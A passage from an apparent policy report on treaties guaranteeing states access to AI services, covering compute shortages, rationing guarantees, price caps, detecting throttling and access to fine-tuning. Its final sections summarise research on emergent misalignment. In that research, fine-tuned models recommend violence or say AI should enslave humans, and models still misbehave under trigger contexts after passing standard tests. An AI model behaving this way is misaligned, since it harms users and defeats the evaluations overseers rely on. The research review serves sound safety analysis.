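The usual remedies for service failures are small. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, credits customers with 10% of the month's bill if uptime falls below 99.9% and 25% if it falls below 99%, but never pays cash, according to the consultancy Redress Compliance. A shortage may not count as a failure. When Google Cloud refuses a pay-as-you-go customer's request for lack of capacity, it leaves the refusal out of the error rate in its service agreement. It does count such refusals for customers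 with standard reserved capacity who are using less than they bought.

A provider can also spread a shortage across all its users instead of refusing some of them. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the researcher Lennart Heim explains that ChatGPT's automatic mode decides which model answers each question, and that Anthropic began using the smaller Claude Sonnet by default. Users may not notice that an answer came from a weaker model.

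### The shortages of 2025 and 2026

Demand for computing power began to exceed supply in late 2025. Token use through OpenAI's API rose from 6 billion a minute in October to 15 billion in late March, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2026) reposted. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported that rents for Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022, rose around 30% between November and April.

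Anthropic struggled most visibly. In late March some of Claude's heaviest users exhausted a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, and the company told subscribers that they would reach their limits faster at peak hours. Alderson, a software blogger, noted from Anthropic's status page that its API had been up 99.26% of the time over 30 days, so it was down for more than five hours. *Silicon ceiling* (2026) reports that outages averaged about 30 minutes a day in April. Dario Amodei, quoted by MindStudio, explained that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year but grew at an annual rate of eightyfold in the first quarter.

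OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, partly to free computing power for other products. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up some opportunities because it lacked capacity. In May it began selling "Guaranteed Capacity" for terms of one to three years, with sales to end when the current allocation ran out. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected capacity to stay short "for some time" and promised to keep enough for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. A state that buys from OpenAI therefore competes with OpenAI's own products as well as with other customers. But the volume a treaty would need is not unusual. TechRadar's *OpenAI will now let your company pay to ensure 'guaranteed capacity'* reports that companies can request more than a billion tokens a minute under the scheme, which is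 more than five times the invented state's average use.

(The restricted launches of Mythos and GPT-5.6 that summer had a different cause, since the American government was worried about security.)

The market can change quickly. On 10 October 2026, Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026) described executives intervening personally in the scramble for resources. Seven weeks later, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut rents on smaller chip clusters by 20% to 35%, and that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that rents were still rising sharply for large clusters with fast connections. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), from a Chinese financial news service, attributes some of the new supply to the American licensing rule of November. About 300 megawatts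 of capacity that overseas customers had been renting now needs new tenants, so American buyers gained supply partly because foreign customers lost it.

One month of easier supply is weak evidence about supply over a treaty that might run for a decade. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to serve them was growing 3.4-fold. It calls these estimates highly uncertain, particularly on the demand side. If they are even roughly right, shortages will return.

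### The supply pinch

Leicht compares an exporter that "pinches" supply without cutting it off to the oil cartel OPEC. The exporter might do this to raise prices, or to free chips for training or for customers at home. A contract gives limited protection because the exporter can claim a technical constraint that the customer cannot check.

A state can't stockpile AI output, so it can prepare for a shortage only by doing known work early, such as translating its archives, or by putting off work that isn't urgent.

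Leicht recommends buying from operators in several places, such as the Gulf, Norway and the importer's own territory, so that no single constraint affects them all. That should help with a local power failure or one company's bad planning, but less with a worldwide chip shortage, which would affect every operator at once.

### The cost of a three-month shortage

Suppose that for three months demand exceeds the provider's capacity by 25%. If the provider rations in proportion to what each customer wants, each gets 80% of that amount. The hypothetical state wants 25 trillion tokens over the three months and receives 20 trillion. It gains $7 from each million tokens, so the 5 trillion it doesn't receive cost it $35 million.

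Giving the state priority would restore those tokens, but the provider would have to take them from other customers. If those customers would pay $10 per million tokens and the state pays $5, the provider forgoes $25 million in extra revenue. Because a million tokens are worth $12 to the state, the state and the provider together still gain $10 million. That gain disappears if other customers would pay $12.

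The calculation assumes that requests are refused at random. A state that can choose which requests to drop will drop the least valuable. Outside the critical 1%, a million tokens are worth about $7 and cost $5, so losing 5 trillion tokens costs the state only about $10 million. Giving every request priority would then be a bad bargain, since it would still cost the provider $25 million.

If refusals fall at random, nearly $25 million of the $35 million loss comes from emergency medicine and the power grid. Giving priority to those uses alone would take 50 billion tokens from other customers and cost the provider about $250,000, a hundredth of the loss it would prevent. The state should ask for this first, along with the right to decide how to divide the rest of its supply.

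### Four guarantees when demand grows tenfold

A treaty could promise a minimum number of tokens, a fixed share of the provider's capacity, the same treatment as customers in the provider's home state, or strict priority. Suppose the provider can serve 10,000 trillion tokens a year, just enough to meet demand, and the state with guaranteed access uses 1% of them. Demand from the state and all other customers then grows tenfold in a year, while capacity grows 3.4-fold, as in Epoch AI's estimates.

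| Guarantee | Tokens the state receives | Part of its new demand |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 100 trillion tokens | 100 trillion | 10% |
| 1% of capacity | 340 trillion | 34% |
| Equal treatment, with pro rata rationing | 340 trillion | 34% |
| Strict priority | 1,000 trillion | 100% |

A guaranteed minimum of computing power is the easiest promise to write, check and finance. It keeps existing services running but leaves almost nothing for new ones unless the treaty raises it each year.

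A fixed share of computing power grows with the provider, but the parties have to agree on which total it is a share of. Heim mentions reports that about 60% of AI companies' computing went to research and development, which leaves 40% for serving customers. On those figures, 1% of all computing equals 2.5% of the computing that serves customers. If the treaty counts only computing that serves customers, the provider can reduce the amount the state receives by moving chips to a training run. Either version requires an auditor who can see figures the company would rather keep secret.

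Equal treatment gives the same result as the fixed share here only because the state's demand grows as fast as everyone else's. If the state's demand grew twentyfold, equal treatment would supply about twice as much as the share, which makes it attractive to a country that is adopting AI late. It places little burden on the provider, but it protects the state against discrimination, not scarcity. The text also has to name the customers whose treatment the state's must equal. A state with the same rights as an ordinary pay-as-you-go customer would be near the back of the queue, far behind American companies with reserved capacity.

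Strict priority meets all the state's demand, but the provider could hardly agree to it without a cap. It would take 660 trillion more tokens from other customers than equal treatment would, at a cost of $3.3 billion a year if those customers would again pay $5 more per million. The guarantee also weakens as more states obtain it, because the provider has to ration customers with priority too once they account for more than 34% of demand.

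The best combination seems to be strict priority for a short list of critical uses, a minimum for other uses that rises with the provider's capacity, and equal treatment above that minimum. The recipient also needs a separate term on price, because these guarantees won't help a state that can't afford the tokens. Heim says companies have so far preferred rate limits to higher prices, so that everybody gets some service, but he expects them to ration more by price eventually.

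### How gas and electricity suppliers handle shortages

Gas companies have long had to finance expensive equipment for a few large buyers. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for a minimum quantity of gas each year whether or not it takes it, and often has the right to take the unused part later. The seller can borrow against that income, and many contracts require the seller to compensate the buyer if it delivers too little.

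The hypothetical state could promise to pay for at least 80 trillion tokens a year at $5 per million, or $400 million. In return, the provider would owe it $7 for every million tokens it failed to deliver. If other customers offered $10 per million, the provider would gain $5 by diverting tokens to them but owe the state $7, so it would do better to deliver. If they offered $20, it would divert the tokens, and the $7 would cover the state's loss. This works for routine paperwork but not for emergency medicine, where the loss is $495 per million tokens and the money arrives too late to help the patient.

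Ordinary service credits would deter the provider less. Even if a three-month shortage counted as downtime, a 25% credit on the state's $100 million bill would be $25 million, the same amount the provider would earn by diverting the tokens.

Force majeure clauses excuse a party when an event beyond its control stops it from performing. An earthquake that destroys a data centre should qualify, but the treaty should expressly exclude higher demand, a better offer and the provider's own training run. The Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales in the United States, offers a partial model. Higher costs alone do not normally excuse a seller under the code. A seller who can fill only some orders must divide the goods fairly, though it may count its own manufacturing needs. These rules cover goods, so the parties to an AI service agreement would probably need to write similar ones into their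 contract.

Proving that a supplier's excuse is false can take years. Russia's Gazprom declared force majeure in 2022 after cutting gas deliveries to Europe, and the German utility Uniper rejected the claim. A tribunal awarded Uniper more than €13 billion in 2024, but the German government had to nationalise the company before the ruling.

Curtailment rules avoid some of these disputes by settling in advance who loses supply first. Pipeline operators sell firm service and a cheaper interruptible service, and cut off interruptible customers first. The European Union's gas security regulation of 2017 goes further by protecting households and certain essential services across borders. As a last resort, and for compensation, a member state must reduce supply to its own unprotected customers if a connected neighbour can't supply its protected ones. An equivalent rule for AI would serve a recipient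 state's hospitals before office chatbots in the provider's home state.

A list of priority users has to include whatever the critical services depend on. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, grid operators cut power to gas facilities that nobody had registered as critical, which left power stations with even less fuel. Similarly, a hospital's priority access to AI would be of little use if the company that runs its software had no priority.

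### Detecting quiet throttling

Policy, as well as scarcity, can make a service slow. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that a state sharing its models could deliberately limit their speed or the number of copies running at once, which would look the same as a shortage to a user abroad.

Providers' published figures don't show who is served first when computing power runs short. OpenAI warns on its status page that its availability figures combine all tiers and models, and that an individual customer's experience may differ. In the forum thread *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a paying customer reported finding no data to check whether OpenAI was delivering the speed it had promised.

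The recipient should therefore keep its own log of refusals, waiting times and tokens per second. It should also record the service tier, which OpenAI and Anthropic include in their responses. Even a small log can be informative. In *~4–5% 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED Errors on Vertex AI*, a Google customer well below its quota reports that about 4.6% of 1,987 requests failed even after retries. If those requests were a fair sample, the true rate was probably between 3.7% and 5.5%, far too high for a service that promised 99% success.

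A recipient state can check whether slow service comes from discrimination or a chip shortage by sending the same prompts at the same moment from its own territory and from an account in the provider's home state. If both sets of requests slow down, the provider is probably short of chips. If only those from the recipient's territory slow down, the recipient has grounds for complaint. Tokens per second is the better measure of speed, because distance mainly delays the first token.

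Detecting the substitution of a weaker model requires a quality test with secret questions. Suppose the promised model answers 80% correctly and the substitute 70%. Comparing 290 answers from the day of delivery with 290 new ones gives a four-in-five chance of detecting the switch, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the provider uses the weaker model for only one request in five, the average score falls by two points, and the same reliability requires about 6,500 answers in each round. At 5,000 tokens an answer, those two rounds would cost about $325 in total. Testing at the busiest hours would make partial substitution easier to detect.

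A lower score doesn't prove that the model has changed. Early in 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said Anthropic had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. The recipient should test with fixed settings as well as the defaults, and send its questions from ordinary accounts so that the provider can't give them special treatment. These tests can show a decline but not its cause, so the treaty should let a neutral auditor inspect the provider's logs after a failed test.

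## What kind of price protection is worth having?

Dennis and colleagues point out that in countries where the average income is $1,145 a year or less, a $20 monthly chatbot subscription costs more than a fifth of that income. For such a country, a promise about price may determine whether it gets anything from the guarantee at all. Such a promise is difficult to write because AI has several prices, which do not rise and fall together.

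### Tokens, new models and finished tasks

The average price of a token fell steeply in 2026. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that its customers were paying $0.68 per million tokens in September, down from $1.15 in March. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, a daily usage-weighted average across more than 300 models, stood at $0.65 on 21 November. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the index had peaked at $2.07 in late May.

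OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices, but customers also moved to cheaper models. Silicon Data's head of research attributes the fall in average prices to a shift to open-weight models. But Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that only 3.6% of Ramp's customers use open or Chinese models, and that companies are instead choosing OpenAI's and Anthropic's mid-tier products. Software agents also lower the average price per token, because they repeatedly reread cached text, which is billed at a very low rate. The invented state pays about $5 per million tokens when 64% of them are cached text. If its mix became 95% cached text, 4% new input and 1% output, it would pay $0.91 per million at the same list prices.

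The newest models have not become cheap in the same way. Claude Fable 5 launched in June at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8 according to Finout, a company that tracks cloud costs. Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5.1 and a fifth less for Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same cut between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. By contrast, Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at an introductory price of $2 for input and $10 for output, due to double on 1 December.

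| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Price of its predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $10 and $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $10 and $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $2 and $10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from December | $4 | $20 | $2 and $12 |

The longer record is similar. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that from 2020 to 2026 prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, with no clear trend for flagships. The contrast may be exaggerated, because Du defines flagships partly by a price above $5 per million input tokens, so a model that became much cheaper would drop out of the class.

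AI gets cheaper fastest at a fixed level of ability. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models on those tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were bigger and did more reasoning.

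The price of a token can rise while the price of a result falls. In an example from Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to solve the same share that December. The total cost fell to roughly a third, although each token must have cost nearly three times as much. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks, so everyday work may not be getting cheaper as quickly.

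The cost of a task can also rise while the token price falls. Suppose a tax office's model uses 40,000 tokens to check a return, which costs 20 cents at $5 per million. If its replacement uses 100,000 tokens at $4 per million, each check costs twice as much even though the token price has dropped by a fifth. A state whose language needs more tokens for the same text starts with a higher bill. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* found that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose thirteenfold in the year to January 2026. It also reports that Uber used up its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months, which a limit on the token price would not have prevented.

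### A cap in dollars

The simplest protection is a fixed cap. With a cap of $4 per million tokens, the invented state saves $100 million a year on its 100 trillion tokens when the market price is $5, and nothing when it is $3. The treaty must let the state pay the market price whenever that is lower. If it fixes the price at $4 instead, the state overpays by $100 million a year once the market price reaches $3. A price that fell as fast as Ramp's average did would go from $5 to $2.95 in six months.

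If the market price rises to $8, the cap is worth $308 million a year to the state, less than the $400 million difference between the market and capped prices of its tokens. The state's routine uses are worth only $7 per million tokens, so without a cap it would stop paying for them and keep only the critical 1%, from which it would gain $492 million a year. With the cap it gains $800 million. Prices usually rise that far because chips are scarce, and then the provider loses the full $400 million because it could have sold all those tokens to somebody else. That gives it a strong reason to serve the state slowly or retire the model early, so a low cap needs a volume guarantee too.

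Open-weight models also limit the value of a price cap. An open-weight model three quarters as useful as the best model, at a seventh of the price, gives the state a net gain of about $4.50 per million tokens of routine work. The best model would have to cost less than about $2.50 per million tokens to give a larger gain. A $4 cap is therefore worth nothing for routine work to a state free to use open-weight models, but it may be worth a lot to a state that has agreed to avoid Chinese ones.

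The cap also does little for the critical uses, so the state needs a good price mainly for its paperwork. Even at $50 per million tokens, the critical uses would cost the state only $45 million a year more than they do now, and it would certainly pay that.

A cap can also fall on a schedule. When Britain privatised British Telecom in 1984, the government limited annual increases in the company's main prices to inflation minus three percentage points, so customers shared in the expected savings. An AI cap would need to fall much faster and apply to a given level of ability. A $4 cap that fell by 40% a year would reach $1.44 after two years. By then, that should comfortably cover the computing cost of today's best model but could be less than the computing cost of a new one, so the parties would have to set a new starting price for each new model.

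### Caps tied to an index

Tying the cap to a market average saves the parties from guessing how prices will move, but the choice of average matters a great deal. At the May peak, the state's $5 was 2.4 times Silicon Data's index. If the treaty had fixed that ratio, the cap would have fallen to $1.57 by 21 November, below the $2 it costs the provider to serve the tokens. Silicon Data explains that the index moves when providers change their prices, but also when customers switch models, when models enter or leave the basket and when the balance of input and output changes. A provider would be losing money because other companies' customers had chosen cheaper products. A rush to expensive models would instead hurt the state by raising its cap without any provider raising a price.

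A better basket would contain named models of similar ability and keep each model's share fixed for a year, as statisticians do for consumer prices. The cap should follow a quarterly average, because Silicon Data's index dropped 18% in one week of November. The drafters should also specify whether later corrections count, because published figures can change. In September, Ramp reported that its 2026 peak was $1.15, in March, but six weeks later Phillips reported it as $1.22, in late February.

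The alternative is to tie the cap to what computing costs. Silicon Data also tracks rents for Nvidia's chips, which in November were $3.10 an hour for an H100 and $6.94 for the newer B200. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) reports that CME Group, which runs a large futures exchange in Chicago, planned to let companies trade futures on both rents from that date. A provider could use the futures to insure itself against a rise in rents during a long contract. But according to Campbell's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, the launch slipped because CME did not have regulatory approval in time.

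Chip rents are a poor guide to the cost of a token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone cut the cost of a given result by two-thirds each year, and Du attributes almost none of the fall in token prices to hardware. A price cap tied to chip rents would pass the cost of every chip shortage on to the state and let the provider keep the savings from better software. The 30% rise in H100 rents up to April 2026 would have raised a $5 cap to $6.50.

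### Discounts and most-favoured-nation clauses

A price set at a percentage off the list price falls with the market but offers no protection when the market rises. Its weakness is that the provider sets the list price. Anthropic states on its rate card that promotional prices are not list prices and do not change them. If a treaty had given the state 20% off a list price of $4 for Gemini 4 Argon's input tokens, the state would have paid $3.20 in November while any new customer paid $2. The discount should apply to the lowest publicly offered price that day, including promotions.

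Public offers leave out private deals. A most-favoured-nation clause is meant to cover those too, by guaranteeing that the buyer pays no more than the lowest price given to any comparable buyer. But the clause can deter discounts. Suppose the provider would like to give $1 off per million tokens to a small clinic network that uses 100 billion tokens a year, at a cost of $100,000. If the invented state has a most-favoured-nation clause, the provider must also take $1 off per million on the state's 100 trillion tokens, which costs another $100 million. The provider will therefore refuse the clinics the discount, so the clause saves the state nothing and the clinics pay more.

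American drug makers faced the same incentive from 1991, when Congress required them to give Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, a rebate that reflected the best price any private buyer got. In 1996 the Congressional Budget Office found that the average best discount on brand-name drugs had shrunk from about 37% in 1991 to about 19% in 1994. In a 1997 study of the rule in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, the economist Fiona Scott Morton found that prices of branded drugs with generic competitors rose by 4% on average, while those of patented drugs did not change significantly, and hospitals saw little difference.

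So the damage was not universal and fell mainly on buyers who had been getting large discounts. Like a patented drug, a frontier model has few close substitutes, which suggests that its list price might not move much either. Other poor countries asking for special terms would be the most likely to lose out. The effect also depends on the buyer's size. A customer wanting as many tokens as the state could still get $1 off, because the provider would earn $200 million from the new business and lose $100 million on the old.

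Drug companies raised their prices to the Department of Veterans Affairs after the rule took effect, so in 1992 Congress exempted those sales from the best-price calculation. An AI treaty would need similar exemptions for research grants, humanitarian projects and poorer states, though each one would make the clause easier to evade as well as less harmful to others.

### Prices scaled to income

For decades, vaccine makers have charged poor countries less than rich ones. In 2013 the vaccine alliance Gavi obtained the human papillomavirus vaccine for $4.50 a dose, when rich countries could pay more than $100. The poorest countries contribute 20 cents a dose towards most vaccines, and Gavi covers the rest. A country's share rises with its income, and once its income passes the eligibility threshold, it has eight years to take over the full cost.

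Lower prices for poorer buyers can benefit both sides, which a cap rarely does. A poorer state might value 100 trillion tokens a year at only $4 per million. At a price of $5, it buys nothing and the provider earns nothing. At $3, the state and the provider each gain $100 million a year, as long as the provider has spare chips. The price should be set as a percentage of the market price rather than in dollars, so that it falls when the market does. It would also rise with the market, so the state needs a cap as well in case the market price doubles.

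The provider will agree only if the cheap supply stays in the poor country. Vaccines are fairly hard to divert because UNICEF delivers them to governments, which give them to children in public clinics. Pills are easier to divert. In 2002 investigators found that traders had shipped GlaxoSmithKline's cut-price HIV drugs, meant for Africa, back to Europe. The European Union banned such re-imports the next year, and the company began making some of its African tablets red.

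A customer can resell access to a model by passing other people's requests through its own account, even though, as Du argues, it cannot resell the tokens themselves because the model uses them up as it answers. EvoLink's *Claude Fable 5 API Pricing* (2026) shows a reseller offering that model at 10% below Anthropic's list price. If a tenth of the invented state's tokens, bought at $3, went to foreign companies that would otherwise have paid $5, the provider would lose $20 million a year. The provider could limit the cheap supply to verified organisations and cap its yearly volume according to the country's population. A sudden jump in an account's use would then be a reason to investigate.

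### Renamed and bundled products

All these clauses have to name the products they cover, and product names change. OpenAI renamed "Priority processing" as "Fast mode" on 30 July 2026, so a price cap on "Priority processing" would not have matched any current product by August. The company also sells GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT as GPT-6 Pro, according to its price list. A new name can also put a higher price outside the cap. A state with a price cap on Claude Opus models would have had no protection when Anthropic put its best work into Fable at twice the price.

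If a treaty capped only input and output prices, a provider could also get around the cap by raising other charges. For GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store text for 30 minutes, $20 per million to store it for 12 hours, and $10 per thousand web searches.

| Clause | If prices fall | If prices rise | If the provider renames or bundles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | Soon worth nothing | Saves most, but tempts the provider to evade it | Lapses with the old name |
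| Cap tied to token prices | Falls, perhaps below cost | Rises too | Holds if the basket admits new products |
| Cap tied to chip rents | Misses savings from software | Passes on shortages | Holds for tokens, not for extras |
| Discount off list | Follows the list, not promotions | No protection | New name, new list price |
| Most-favoured-nation | Follows the lowest buyer | Helps only if someone else pays less | Free extras can hide another buyer's discount |
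| Percentage set by income | Follows the market | Rises in proportion | Needs a rule for new products |

The parties could avoid much of this by capping the cost of finished work. They would agree on a few hundred typical jobs, such as checking a tax return or summarising a patient's notes, and run them every quarter on the model the state uses. If the total cost at the same quality rose above the agreed level, the provider would refund the difference across the state's whole bill. This would protect the state from increases caused by wordier models, new names or separate charges. The provider would want to exclude jobs that the state had made harder, and the state would have to keep some jobs secret so that nobody could tune a model to them.

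### Low entry prices

The lowest prices any government has obtained came without a treaty or any promise to limit AI development. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, announced deals under its OneGov programme. OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic offered Claude for $1. Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini through 2026. In September xAI offered a price of 42 cents for 18 months. A recipient state should therefore be slow to give up its own AI development for a cheap first year.

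The OpenAI and Anthropic announcements set no price for the second year. Anthropic's deal ended before then, and its low price gave agencies no right to continued service. In February 2026, after a dispute over military use of Claude, President Trump told agencies to stop using the company's products, and the General Services Administration ended the agreement.

Microsoft's earlier offer is a better example of what a supplier can gain when a free period ends. In 2021 the company gave federal agencies free upgrades to its more expensive security software for a limited time. Renee Dudley reported for ProPublica in 2024 that former Microsoft employees described this as a plan to win paying customers, since the software would be costly and disruptive to remove once installed. Agencies later paid for the upgrades.

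Businesses that buy AI seem less tied to their suppliers. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* found that the heaviest users buy from several vendors, and Ramp's chief economist told Phillips that billions of dollars of spending can move between providers when a new model appears. But those firms have engineers who can switch models in an afternoon, while a ministry may need a new tender, a security review and months of retraining.

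For the invented state, a free first year saves $500 million. If changing supplier afterwards would cost $300 million, the provider can charge $1 per million tokens above the market price for three years before the state would do better to leave. The state would still be $200 million ahead. But if ministries come to rely so heavily on one model during the free year that leaving would cost $800 million, the provider can overcharge the state by $300 million more than the free year saved. Leicht's advice to build software that can switch between models would reduce that risk. The state should also agree on the second-year price before it accepts the free year, and give a second supplier enough of the routine work to keep switching cheap.

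## What may the recipient change about the model?

Providers train one model for customers everywhere, so it reflects other people's assumptions about which law applies, what schools should teach and which questions to refuse. A recipient state can correct some of these without altering the model's weights, but other changes do alter them. As the state gains more power to change the model, the provider can check and reverse fewer of the changes.

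### From written instructions to the weights

The most limited right is to write standing instructions that the state's software attaches to every request, such as an order to apply the national tax code. If the invented state's requests average 10,000 tokens and the instructions add 2,000 tokens to each, they cost about $4 million a year at Anthropic's rate for cached text. The state's AI use is worth $1.2 billion a year before subtracting what the state pays for it, so the instructions cover their cost if they raise that value by a third of one percent.

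The state can also connect the model to national documents, using software that searches the country's statutes or clinical guidelines and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. If one request in ten needed 3,000 tokens of such text at $8 per million, the bill would be $24 million a year, a fifth of what those requests are worth. That is a large share, but an answer based on another country's tax law may be worth nothing. The ministry can also update a document on the day the law changes.

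Refusal settings control how readily the model declines a request. A grid operator may need the model to analyse malicious software, which ordinary safeguards might lead it to refuse. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* show that a more permissive version of Gemini 4 Neon for defensive cybersecurity went on sale to approved customers on 23 November 2026, five days after the ordinary version. A provider can also withdraw such a setting. For example, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow it to suspend or end a customer's place in its trusted-access programmes with the notice, "if any", that each programme's terms specify.

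Fine-tuning changes the weights. It suits repetitive specialist work, such as sorting benefit claims into a ministry's own categories. If the provider runs the training, it can inspect the data and delete the result. A state that fine-tunes on its own machines can use medical records it would never send abroad, but then the provider cannot see what went in. Possession of the weights goes furthest, since the holder can remove every safeguard and nobody can take the copy back. (Keeping those weights safe from thieves is a separate problem.)

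| Right | Main value to the state | Main cost to the provider | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Local rules and tone | Almost none | Read them and override them |
| National documents | Correct local facts | Almost none, and it sells more tokens | See the passages sent, refuse requests |
| Refusal settings | Cyber defence, some medical and legal work | Vetting users, risk of misuse | Monitor use, withdraw the setting |
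| Fine-tuning on the provider's machines | Repetitive specialist work | Testing and hosting another version | Inspect the data, test or delete the version |
| Fine-tuning on local machines | Use of secret or personal data | Losing sight of the data, higher risk of theft | Test the result if the state cooperates, withhold updates |
| Holding the weights | Independence from the provider | Lost sales, misuse it cannot stop | Withhold the next model |

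### What providers offer on their newest models

Any customer with API access can write instructions and add documents. Fine-tuning is harder to get, and OpenAI is phasing it out. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers on 7 May 2026 and to inactive ones on 2 July. The remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Tuned models keep running only until OpenAI retires the base model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both retire on 14 January 2027, so a customer who tuned GPT-4.1 on the last possible day could use the result for nine days.

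Microsoft (2026) announced in May that customers it approves could use reinforcement fine-tuning on GPT-5. This method trains the model to favour answers that a grader scores highly. GPT-5 is already an old model, and OpenAI will remove it from its API on 11 December 2026.

Anthropic has never offered much fine-tuning. It stated in its documentation in April 2026 that the Claude API did not offer fine-tuning, though interested customers could ask their contact at the company. *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku. That model dates from March 2024, and customers can tune it in only one American region.

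Google, by contrast, is expanding fine-tuning, though its newer models initially lacked it. In the spring of 2026, a customer asked on a Google forum what to do about a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro that was due to shut down in June, and whose successors nobody could yet tune (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*). On 20 November, Google made fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of its faster and cheaper models. Its release notes for the three Gemini 4 models that went on general sale that month list many features, but not tuning.

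A state buying access in December 2026 could fine-tune a fairly recent Google model. Under the public offers for the best models, it could only add instructions and documents and, if approved, loosen the model's refusals. The state could also fine-tune an open-weight model. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a service that can adjust all the weights of models such as Llama 3.1.

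A tuned open-weight model may be enough for routine work, where the invented state already does better with cheap open-weight models. Its critical uses are worth $500 per million tokens, so a tuned open-weight model at a seventh of the best model's price would have to be about 99% as useful to justify switching. If tuning the best model made it 5% more useful for those purposes, the state would gain $25 million a year. The fine-tuning right worth bargaining for is therefore the right to tune the best model, which the leading providers do not publicly offer.

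### What fine-tuning can do to safeguards

Providers have good reason to be careful about fine-tuning. It can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless, according to earlier research reviewed in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). A ministry that trains a model on ordinary correspondence could make it more willing to help a criminal.

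Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The tuned model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as recommending violence or declaring that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time.

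In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had explicitly asked for flaws, for example, for a lesson. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. A reviewer can easily miss that intent. In another experiment, the training data were only number sequences, and the tuned model still gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions were formatted like the training data.

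A limit on computation would not prevent this. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so training a trillion-weight model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The MIRI draft treaty would allow over five thousand times that much computation for further training of an existing model.

How worried should a ministry be? Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause the effect and tested them on eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions from the training subject. They measured each change as a share of the room left for getting worse:

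(rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. On this scale, a model that deceived in half of the test cases and then shifted by 0.425, as Gemma-4-31B did on deception, would deceive in about 71% of them. When the researchers trained the models on the same prompts with good answers, the shift was close to zero. That is reassuring for a ministry with sound data, though each result comes from a single training run. Qwen3.8-27B may also have shifted so little because its design led the training method to leave much of the model untouched.

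It is less clear whether a provider can repair a damaged model. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Models seemed to recover quickly after a little corrective training, but most of that recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies, including mixing in good data and retraining on good data afterwards. After any of the three, a model could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a particular context triggered it.

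The choice of test matters too. Domingues and colleagues trained models on insecure code, and these scored zero for misalignment on average on the eight questions Betley's team had used. Yet the broader tests showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, which is the failure that matters most for a benefits office.

### Local law, custom and hidden facts

A model that does exactly what its government wants may also be a problem. The government may ask for answers that respect its laws and customs, but it may also ask for answers that keep its citizens from learning something.

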